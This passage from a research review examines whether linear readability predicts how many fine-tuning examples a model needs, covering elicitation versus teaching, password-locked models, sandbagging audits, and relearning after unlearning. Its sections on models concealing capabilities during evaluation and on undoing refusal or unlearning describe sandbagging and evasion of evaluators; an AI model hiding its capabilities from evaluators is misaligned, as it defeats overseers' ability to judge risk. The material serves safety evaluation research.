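1. Set aside the held-out subjects, which the probe never sees.
2. Divide the fine-tuning subjects into ten parts and hide one.
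3. Divide the other nine parts into five, and use these to find the layer where the probe works best.
4. Fit a probe at that layer on all nine parts and predict the answers for the hidden part.
5. Repeat until each part has been the hidden one.

So the probe that makes predictions for a subject is fitted, and its layer chosen, without any data from that subject. The final score is the accuracy of these predictions minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

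### Readability against recall

The experiment covered 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some base models and others trained as assistants. The 70 relations included the headquarters of a company and the official language of the country a town is in. Mehri and Schütze calculated correlations across the relations separately for each model, and the table shows the range over the 11 models.

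| Predictor of generalization | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity, with all controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for pre-linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The full set of controls consists of recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large body of pretraining text. Controlling for something means removing the part of a correlation that it can account for. With *P* for pre-linearity, *G* for generalization and *R* for recall, the formula for a single control is

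*r*(*P*, *G* given *R*) = [*r*(*P*, *G*) − *r*(*P*, *R*) *r*(*G*, *R*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*P*, *R*)²)(1 − *r*(*G*, *R*)²)]

Suppose that generalization has a correlation of 0.90 with pre-linearity and 0.70 with recall, and that the two predictors have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Controlling for recall then lowers pre-linearity's correlation with generalization only to 0.84, while controlling for pre-linearity lowers recall's to 0.46. Both results are within the ranges that Mehri and Schütze found. Much of recall's apparent predictive power comes from its overlap with pre-linearity, although recall seems to retain some of its own.

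The choice of labels had almost no effect on the correlation. On the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. New random assignments of animals to answers gave almost the same result.

The models' mistakes provide another kind of evidence. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze converted 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they stood for and checked which simple explanations would have produced the same wrong answer, splitting the credit equally when several matched. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 11.5%,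 compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

The probe exceeds the shuffled figure by about three times as much as recall does. The comparison is between subjects within a relation, so the difference does not simply reflect some relations being harder than others. Still, for more than three-quarters of the errors, the probe received no credit.

Part of the main correlation may also have a simpler explanation, which is that some relations are hard for any learner. Relabeling changes the names of the groups but not which subjects belong together, so the probe and the fine-tuned model learn nearly the same sorting task from nearly the same training subjects. A town's region, for instance, may be easier to guess from its name than its elevation is. A misleading town name could even cause both learners to make the same mistake.

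Predicting each model's generalization from a different model's probe scores would be one way to check this. If those predictions were just as good, the difficulty of the relations would explain most of the result, and each model's own geometry would add little.

### Why a model can recall a fact without being able to build on it

Language models process text from left to right, so in the prompt "Paris is located in", the hidden state at "Paris" cannot depend on the words that follow. A probe at that token therefore finds what the model computes about Paris before it processes the rest of the prompt. Recalling the continent is less demanding, because the model can use the rest of the prompt to look it up.

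The prompts about emblems never mention continents. If the hidden states for European places already have something in common, fine-tuning only has to connect it to "crab". Otherwise, the model must learn to look up the continent without being prompted to, or memorize each place separately. Memorizing would give perfect accuracy on the training subjects but wouldn't help with Munich, which isn't one of them.

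Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced an extreme version of this difference in *Physics of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of these people. When pretraining included only one biography per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the text, but their accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero. The models had stored each person's details across the words of the biography instead of attaching them to the name.

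When pretraining varied the wording or shuffled the sentences, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the hidden states at the name, and fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions about people it had not covered. Without that variation, no choice of model size or fine-tuning settings let the models answer those questions. Fine-tuning used six questions about each of half the people, or 300,000 examples, so for some facts even a very large number of examples is not enough.

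Recall of a fact can also stop improving while the fact is still becoming easier to generalize from. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) had a model memorize 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless symbol in place of a phrase such as "was written by". The model was then fine-tuned on 50 of the facts in ordinary language and tested with new wordings.

| Passes of memorization | Recall with the symbol | Accuracy with new wordings | Probability of the right answer |
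|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

Between 6 and 20 training passes, recall stayed at 100%, but the model became better at using the facts after the same fine-tuning. Its hidden states for the facts also formed clusters during memorization. Wu and colleagues did not use readability to predict the outcome, so the clusters could be a by-product of longer training.

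### From accuracy to the number of examples

Mehri and Schütze measured accuracy after training on a given set of subjects, which gives only partial information about how many examples each relation needs. Suppose that after fine-tuning on 40 subjects per relation, accuracy on held-out subjects is 80% for relation A and 50% for relation B. If adding subjects never lowers accuracy, A needs at most 40 subjects to reach 60%, and B needs more than 40. The same reasoning applies to any threshold between the two accuracies, so the more accurate relation needs fewer examples to reach it.

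The size of the difference is unknown, so B might need 45 subjects or 4,500. The order could even be reversed at a threshold of 90%, because learning curves can cross, as in the parity example from Whitney and colleagues. The relations also had different numbers of subjects. Correlations were still 0.82 to 0.89 after controlling for this, but a statistical control is weaker evidence than training the same model on 10, 20 and 40 subjects from the same relation.

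Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, with seven training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples for each task. Accuracy on some tasks rose with only 50 examples, but on others it barely changed until the training set was much larger. Accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict which tasks would need more examples.

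To summarize a learning curve, Je and Raffel rescaled it so that 0 is the accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable accuracy, usually that of people. They then took the area under the curve, *A*, with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. An area near 1 means that a few examples are enough. They approximated the whole curve by

accuracy = *x*^((1 − *A*)/*A*)

where *x* is the position on the logarithmic scale, from 0 to 1. If the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, a task with an area of 0.8 gets 90% of the way to the best accuracy with about 270 examples. A task with an area of 0.5 needs about 2,100.

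The best predictor of this area was the agreement between gradients. Je and Raffel computed the gradient for each of the 32 examples on which the untouched model was least confident, and took the median cosine similarity over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median's rank correlation with the area was 0.675, and predictions based on it were off by 0.086 on average. The size of the gradients and the model's confidence did not predict the area reliably. Gradient agreement was also the best predictor in two other models.

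This is direct evidence that a measurement before fine-tuning can predict how many examples a task needs. But it measures the geometry of gradients, and Je and Raffel did not compare it with a probe. Gradient geometry and linear readability are linked when only the final weights change, as in the analysis by Deshpande and colleagues. Whether readable concepts also produce agreeing gradients when all the weights change is a separate question, and the 30 tasks would be good for testing it because their learning curves are already known.

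Wu and colleagues varied the number of facts in the second stage from 50 down to 1. Training for eight passes on a single fact in a single wording gave 75% to 76% accuracy on the 100 author facts with new wordings. Before this stage, accuracy averaged 36% over five relations. One example could have such a large effect because the model had already memorized the facts and only had to learn what the symbol meant.

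### From facts to refusals

The new labels in Mehri and Schütze's experiment do not conflict with anything the model already does, whereas harmful fine-tuning has to overcome a trained tendency to refuse. The results therefore support the geometric account of how a model attaches a new output to a concept it already has, which is closer to elicitation than to removal. They give no information about how many examples it takes to remove an existing response.

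The relations, which each have between five and 86 possible answers, also differ widely in how readable they are. How well probes detect harmful requests varies much less between models, so the correlations may not carry over to comparisons of the models' refusals.

Finally, Mehri and Schütze measured readability but did not change it. Relations that are easy to read may have some other property that helps fine-tuning and that their four controls do not capture. Changing readability directly would give stronger evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li came close with their rewritten biographies, but the extra variety in pretraining may also have taught their models to handle new wordings. The experiment that fed true city coordinates into a small model was more direct, but it did not measure the number of examples needed.

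The closest experiment to such an intervention for refusal used very small networks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, with examples in the prompt showing which one to copy. One group of networks saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. The other group saw mostly one task at first, then gradually moved to an equal mix. A linear probe could clearly identify which task a prompt called for only in the second group.

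Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one of the tasks. The networks with readable tasks kept performing the other, while those in the first group often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning. Readable concepts may help fine-tuning change one behavior without affecting related ones. The experiment measured how far refusal spread, but not how many examples the networks needed to learn it.

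The order of pretraining also affected things other than readability. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled attention in the second layer, accuracy in the first group fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the second group, it fell to 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other, so the two tasks depended on partly separate components. After fine-tuning, refusal depended mainly on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. This separation could explain why refusal did not spread, in which case the task's readability would only be a sign of the separation.

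## Does a low example count show that a capability was already there?

Mehri and Schütze could check what their models knew about Paris before training them. Researchers often lack such a check, so they infer from a low example count that the model must already have had the capability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. According to the paper, "the most natural explanation" is that the ability was already present in the pretrained weights.

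According to the geometric view, a few examples are enough because the model already represents the relevant concepts. If a model can also learn something entirely new from a few examples, low example counts are weaker evidence for that explanation.

### Why elicitation and teaching look alike

Two models can get the same test score before fine-tuning and both score well afterward, even if one already had the skill and the other had to learn it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate these two cases.

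The difference matters for judging what people could get a model to do. If a dangerous skill is latent, someone with a handful of examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out. If the skill is absent, they need enough data to teach it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as a safeguard against underestimating models. But an evaluation only limits what outsiders could achieve if the evaluators are at least as capable as the outsiders, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*

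Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what the original model can produce within a practical budget of samples. Training that makes such behavior more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behavior within reach is creation. They use the standard formula for reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers and a reward *R* scores them. If a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model close to its original probabilities *p*₀, the best attainable probabilities are

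*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose a model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the share of correct answers to 13% with *β* at 0.2, and to 96% with *β* at 0.1. The original model could already produce every one of those correct answers, even though the increase looks like a new skill.

Li and Liu propose sampling the original model many times to check whether it already had the capability. In this example, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. The check works poorly for multiple-choice questions, because a model without the capability will soon pick the right option by chance. It can also miss a capability that the model has but almost never shows.

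Some controlled experiments suggest that existing capabilities speed up training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that networks took longer to learn a synthetic counting task if pretraining had not given them a strongly relevant capability. With a small learning rate, networks that had only a weakly relevant capability did not learn the task at all. These experiments compare training time on a single task, and they do not establish an example count below which a capability must already have been present.

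### Hiding a capability behind a password

One way to test elicitation is to hide a capability on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password. The training data had two parts:

- prompts with the password, paired with answers from a strong model
- prompts without the password, paired with answers from a much weaker model

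The password doesn't help with the task, so a model that performs well when given the password has the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They then tried to restore each skill by fine-tuning without the password.

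On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, if the model trained on it for many passes. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer provides more information than a multiple-choice letter and is harder to memorize.

The number of examples needed differed by a factor of hundreds under the same kind of lock, although the capability was present in every case. Needing hundreds of examples, or never reaching the threshold, therefore does not show that a model lacked the capability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations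 left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

Fine-tuning can also improve performance when the training examples don't demonstrate the skill. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the share of correct answers.

#### Carryover between domains

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on others. In math, training on one branch or difficulty level restored performance on the rest as much as training on all of them did. In a model locked on both code and math, training on either one helped restore performance on the other. Training on one MMLU subject usually helped with others, though the effect varied by subject. Training on one domain still helped with others when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

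Demonstrations from a domain not used in the locking were much less effective. The lock had spread to such domains, so the model performed poorly there too without the password, but fine-tuning in one of them did little to remove the lock in other domains.

These results suggest that locking adds a shared switch between good and bad answers instead of damaging each skill separately. If so, the example count measures how hard it is to flip that switch, not how well the model represents algebra or biology. The linear readability of those subjects might then have little effect on the count.

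#### Locks from the start of training

A lock that developers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove, for the same reasons that safety training may be thin. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned the task first and were locked afterward, while others trained on locked data from the start. The networks trained on locked data from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Among networks locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were harder to unlock.

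The difference is modest, and even networks locked from the start needed few demonstrations. All these locks follow a simple rule, which is to perform well if the password is present. A capability that stays hidden for more complicated reasons could be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they specifically trained the hidden skills to a high level, which may have made them easier to elicit than a skill learned incidentally during pretraining.

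#### Rewards without demonstrations

Sometimes evaluators can recognize good answers but cannot write them, so Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and then training on 64 of its best answers.

This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations, but only if the weak answers the model had learned to imitate were good enough. It worked less well in math, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model, which imitated it, rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A model locked to output random tokens did not recover.

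The math result also shows a limit of the check Li and Liu proposed. Without the password, the locked model could appear to have no math skill even after repeated sampling, yet a few demonstrations restored that skill.

#### Quick gains in models with nothing to hide

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its capabilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of them password-locked and three benign, and a second team had to identify the locked ones.

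Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model. But benign models sometimes improved too, so a quick gain did not show that a model was locked. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, even after it was allowed to fine-tune. Training on unlocked tasks did not remove the lock, which agrees with the weak carryover from unlocked domains in the earlier study.

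The benign models may also have had more ability than they showed, for example because they had not answered in the expected format. If so, their gains would still be elicitation. The result counts against the stronger inference that a model which improves after one example was deliberately concealing something.

### Where steering fails and fine-tuning works

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the weights, including activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark had used a similar method to change how a model treated true and false statements.

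Hofstätter and colleagues used ordinary password-locked models and a more robust kind that they called circuit-broken. An ordinary lock trains only the model's output. Circuit-breaking starts with a password-locked model and also trains its internal representations to differ when the password is absent, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

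On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it, although their results suggest that combining methods helps.

Steering moves a model's hidden states along a direction by adding a vector. If steering fails to elicit a capability but fine-tuning succeeds, that is evidence that a capability can be trainable even when researchers could not reach it by steering. There are three reasons not to conclude much from this about whether the capability is linearly readable.

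First, a probe may be able to read a direction that isn't useful for steering. For example, it might identify the correct option perfectly at a layer where adding a vector no longer affects the answer. Second, steering may fail because the researchers chose a poor vector, layer or strength. Prompting worked on the same multiple-choice questions, so the capability could be elicited without changing the weights. Third, steering usually adds the same vector for every prompt, while fine-tuning can change how the model responds to each one.

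Circuit-breaking trains the model's hidden states to differ when the password is absent. This probably makes it easier for a linear probe to tell whether the model is locked, yet it makes the capability harder to elicit, so greater readability would go with a higher example count. However, the correct answer is a more relevant concept for the geometric view than the lock state, and circuit-breaking may have made the answer less readable. Probing for both could show whether the result contradicts or supports the geometric view.

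### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to measure how close a model is to a capability is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and left the rest fixed. The outcome was the share of the performance gap that this recovered:

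recovery = (score with few parameters − score before training) / (score with full fine-tuning − score before training)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%, while full fine-tuning changes billions. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

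Suppose such a curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters, with 100 parameters recovering 50% of the gap and 10,000 recovering 95%. Then 10 parameters recover 19% and 1,000 recover 81%. Going from 10 to 100 parameters, or from 100 to 1,000, adds about 30 points, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 14.

If a few random parameters are enough, full fine-tuning can't require storing much new information in the weights, which suggests that it elicits a capability the model already had. However, this measures the geometry of weight updates rather than representations, and needing few parameters does not imply needing few examples.

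In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning while adjusting only 13 parameters, each of which controls a fixed random change to the weight matrices. The model's average score on six math tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training changed all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them, but the training set had 8,523 problems.

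The number of parameters needed also depended on the training method. With 13 parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how much information the model has to store. In supervised fine-tuning, the model must fit every token of a demonstration, including irrelevant details of wording. In reinforcement learning, if each sampled answer is simply marked right or wrong, four samples provide at most four bits of useful information about a problem.

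Reinforcement learning was the less reliable method for unlocking models, but it needed fewer parameters here. These findings are compatible because a model that already solves most problems produces plenty of correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. That would fit the elicitation account, but the models also differ in architecture, and the experiments covered only math.

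### Counting bits instead of examples

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model learns from its training data. It applies the idea of description length to fine-tuning itself. Before each update, one records the loss on the next example, in bits. The excess description length (EDL) is the total amount by which these losses exceed the final test loss:

EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(*θ*ᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *L*_test(*θ*\*) ]

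Here ℓ is the loss on example *i*, *θ*ᵢ₋₁ is the weights after training on the examples before it, and *L*_test(*θ*\*) is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. Training can make several passes over the data, but the sum uses only the losses from the first pass.

In two hypothetical runs, the loss falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.2 bits per label, and the final test loss is also 0.2.

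| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10 | 1,000 |
| Excess loss on the first example | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Excess loss on the last example | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Average excess loss | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| EDL | 9 bits | 900 bits |

In the shorter run, the excess losses are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and so on down to 0, which add up to 9 bits. If the loss reaches 0.2 only after the last update, the totals for the two runs are 9.9 and 900.9 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between the runs, but the second model absorbed about a hundred times as much information.

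In this example, EDL is proportional to the number of examples. It is more useful when examples differ in how much information they contain. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question, so 300 questions can provide at most 600 bits. One 200-token program also provides 600 bits if the model's loss on it before training is 3 bits per token higher than the trained model's loss on new programs. The gap between one demonstration for code and a few hundred for MMLU could therefore be much smaller in bits than in examples, although Greenblatt and colleagues did not calculate this.

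The same applies to the model that learned to reason from 1,000 samples. Each sample included a written chain of reasoning, so the whole set could contain a lot of information.

#### How the measure distinguishes the two cases

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation as the training set grows, because the first few examples provide most of the useful information. In teaching, it may rise at first. Their explanation uses a task made up of *K* separate concepts, each of which the model learns the first time it sees an example. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every later question about it. With *n* random examples, the average EDL per example is approximately

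(*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)]

For 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives the following values.

| Training examples | EDL per example |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 bits |
| 50 | 0.18 bits |
| 179 | 0.30 bits |
| 500 | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.10 bits |

After 10 examples, the model still fails on about 90 of the 100 concepts, so its test loss remains high and EDL is small. More examples lower the test loss, and EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept. Beyond that, most examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

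The theory comes with a preview of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model a relevant skill first, such as multiplication, changed a later task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise reports that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from one example were often enough.

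These experiments are better evidence than low example counts in ordinary models because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. They show that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the information needed.

#### Format, rare inputs and single examples

Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format of an answer can look like elicitation. Suppose encoding "The answer is 12" takes 10 bits at first, 8 for the wording and 2 for the number. After a few examples, the model has learned the wording and the loss has fallen to 2 bits, but the model is no better at arithmetic. EDL per example then falls early in training, as it does in elicitation, even if the model still has to learn the skill. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

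EDL can also understate a change that affects few inputs. If a rule saves Δ bits per question on a fraction π of the test questions, the average improvement is only πΔ. Saving 5 bits on 1% of questions, for example, improves the average by 0.05 bits. An evaluator who tests on general chemistry might see almost no change after the model has learned something dangerous about one rare kind of compound. Testing on questions about that compound would give a much larger figure.

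The third warning is that a single example can contain many bits. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a question. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the answer is "yes", encoding it takes 10 bits, and the answer identifies the rule. One of the paper's propositions limits the contribution of a yes-or-no label to 1 bit, but only on average, so a label to which the learner gave a very low probability can contribute more.

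In elicitation, an example may only have to show which of a few familiar kinds of answer to give. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "A simple addition problem". Both are true, and one example may be enough to show which kind is wanted. An example count of one could therefore mean that the model only selected between two familiar responses, or that it learned hundreds of bits of information.

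EDL also depends on the training recipe, and it can become negative if long training on a few examples makes the model worse on new ones. Calculating it requires the test loss of the finished model, so it can't be used to predict before training how many examples will be needed.

### From a low count to linear readability

A model can learn small new things from few examples. Mehri and Schütze's models learned to answer "crab" for Paris from four wordings of a single fact. Their ability to then answer correctly for Munich, rather than the low example count, pointed to prior knowledge.

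The same reasoning applies to the locked models. A model that solves hundreds of problems after training on one computer program must have had most of the skill already, because that program does not contain the solutions to the other problems. A low example count is good evidence of an existing capability if the improvement extends well beyond what the examples contain and is more than a change of format, but it is weak evidence without such generalization.

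None of this shows that the capability was linearly readable. A model could store a skill in a form that no linear probe detects and still need only one demonstration to start using it. To test whether readability is related to example count, a study would have to measure readability before fine-tuning and compare it with the number of examples needed.

None of these studies is known to have measured linear readability. The main experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues do not include probes, and the theory of EDL does not use them. Donoway and colleagues explicitly separate their measure from any claim about a model's representations. The abstracts of *The Elicitation Game*, the random-parameter study and *Bits That Count* do not mention measuring linear readability.

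Taylor and colleagues used linear probes to detect deception. The probes correctly flagged one locked model but also raised false alarms on benign models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. One demonstration was enough for every locked model, so there were no differences in example count for the probes to predict.

MMLU would be a better test, because unlocking it took hundreds of examples and how well the unlocking carried over varied by subject. Researchers could train a probe to predict the correct option from a locked model's hidden states on prompts without the password, then count the examples needed to restore performance on each subject. If a single mechanism locks every subject, the counts should be similar regardless of the probe's accuracy. If it matters how readable the answers are, subjects where the probe is more accurate should need fewer examples.

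## Does removed knowledge return quickly when a probe can still read it?

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their locked models still had the hidden skill, because the models used it when given the password. Researchers have no such check for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or a capability. An unlearned model stops giving the right answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights.

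This makes unlearning a natural test of the geometric view. If linear readability determines how many examples are needed, a little training should restore knowledge that a probe can still read after unlearning, while knowledge that no probe can read should return slowly or not at all.

### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

One can measure relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the removed facts and tracking how fast its accuracy rises. As with elicitation and teaching, the rise alone does not show whether the knowledge was in the model before fine-tuning.

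Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and testing it on the other 157. The facts, such as the years of unrelated events, are almost impossible to infer from one another, so a model that gets the test facts right must have kept them in its weights.

Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

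*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity tells us about the other. If the World Health Organization had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should look no different. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on test facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on test facts after the same retraining)

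They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, two of the three methods brought the rate below 35%. Tests on recently taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%.

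The recovery rate measures how much knowledge returns after a fixed amount of retraining, not how many examples it takes to recover that knowledge. As Deeb and Roger point out, relearning speed is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model trained without the facts can serve as that baseline.

The size of the rebound also depends on accuracy before retraining. If unlearning lowers one model's accuracy to 30% and another's to 50%, and retraining brings both to 65%, the first rebounds by 35 points and the second by only 15, even though they end up equally accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by comparing models with nearly identical accuracy after unlearning.

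### Probes on unlearned models

Some networks stop identifying a class after unlearning, even though a linear probe can still read it from their representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten object classes. With two unlearning methods, the classifiers never labeled the removed class correctly, but linear probes still identified it 70% to 75% of the time. A third method reduced the probe's accuracy to 46%, close to the figure for a network retrained without that class. Because a probe can identify a class far better than chance even in a network that never learned it, probe accuracy after unlearning means little without comparison to a retrained network.

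*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe accuracy and relearning scores for the same image classifiers. In one set of results, ten classifiers had each unlearned a different class. Probes recognized the removed classes with 72% to 97% accuracy, about as well as the original network had. The relearning scores depended heavily on the method, ranging from 0.56 to 0.92 with one and from 0.08 to 0.70 with another. Their rank correlations with probe accuracy are about 0.5 and 0.6. Both are positive, as the geometric view predicts, but ten classes are too few to establish a correlation of that size. Some classes are also easier than others for any learner, which could raise both their probe accuracy and their relearning scores, and so inflate the correlations.

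Conversely, a low probe score does not guarantee that knowledge removed from a language model will return slowly. The unlearning method RMU pushes a model's hidden states toward a random vector whenever the input concerns the removed topic. Deeb and Roger mention that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, yet retraining recovered most of the pretrained facts in their tests, which included RMU as one of three methods. Scrambling the hidden states at some layers can apparently make a probe fail while leaving the facts stored in the weights.

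### A readout from 398 unlearned models

The closest test of this question is in *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), where Song, Liu and colleagues examined 398 public models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors by eight methods. They measured how close the removed knowledge still was to the models' output, then retrained some of the models on facts about some of the fictitious authors and tested them on facts about others.

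Their measure, J-Access, does not use a trained probe. It takes a hidden state *h* from the middle or later layers and estimates which words it would lead to:

*z* = *W* · Norm(*J* *h*)

The matrix *J* describes how a small change to the hidden state at this layer affects a later layer, averaged over ordinary text. *W* is the model's final matrix, which turns hidden states into a score for every token. Song and colleagues asked the model questions about each author that left out the author's name, and kept only the questions where the model did not produce the name. They then checked whether part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions.

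J-Access is the share of questions that passed this check, rescaled so that 1 matches the original model and 0 matches a model that never saw the authors. If the shares are 60% for the original, 10% for the model that never saw the authors and 45% for the unlearned model, J-Access is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.7. The median over the 398 models was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to one that never saw the authors.

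Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). J-Access correlated less strongly, at 0.35, with the share of test facts that came back beyond what the model without the authors gained from the same training. That correlation was 0.33 after controlling for general ability and for how well the model had seemed to forget, and only 0.18 among models that passed the usual test of forgetting. A version of the measure that also included words from the answers had a higher correlation, 0.71 within unlearning methods.

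Reading a model's hidden states before retraining can help predict how fast the model will recover, but it did not predict which facts would return. In the analysis Song and colleagues specified in advance, its AUROC was 0.504, about chance. The probability the model assigned to the right answer before retraining was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.582.

This is awkward for the geometric view, which mainly concerns why some concepts within a model need fewer examples than others. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts restores it for all of them. The password locks seemed to work similarly. Mehri and Schütze found that readability predicted generalization within a model, but they compared whole relations, such as which continent a place is in, and the knowledge had not been suppressed beforehand.

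Song and colleagues also tried to lower J-Access by adding a penalty for it during unlearning. The next table compares the resulting models with models from GradDiff, an existing method that raises the loss on the facts to be removed while training on the rest. The depth score comes from swapping hidden states between models and is higher when the removal goes deeper.

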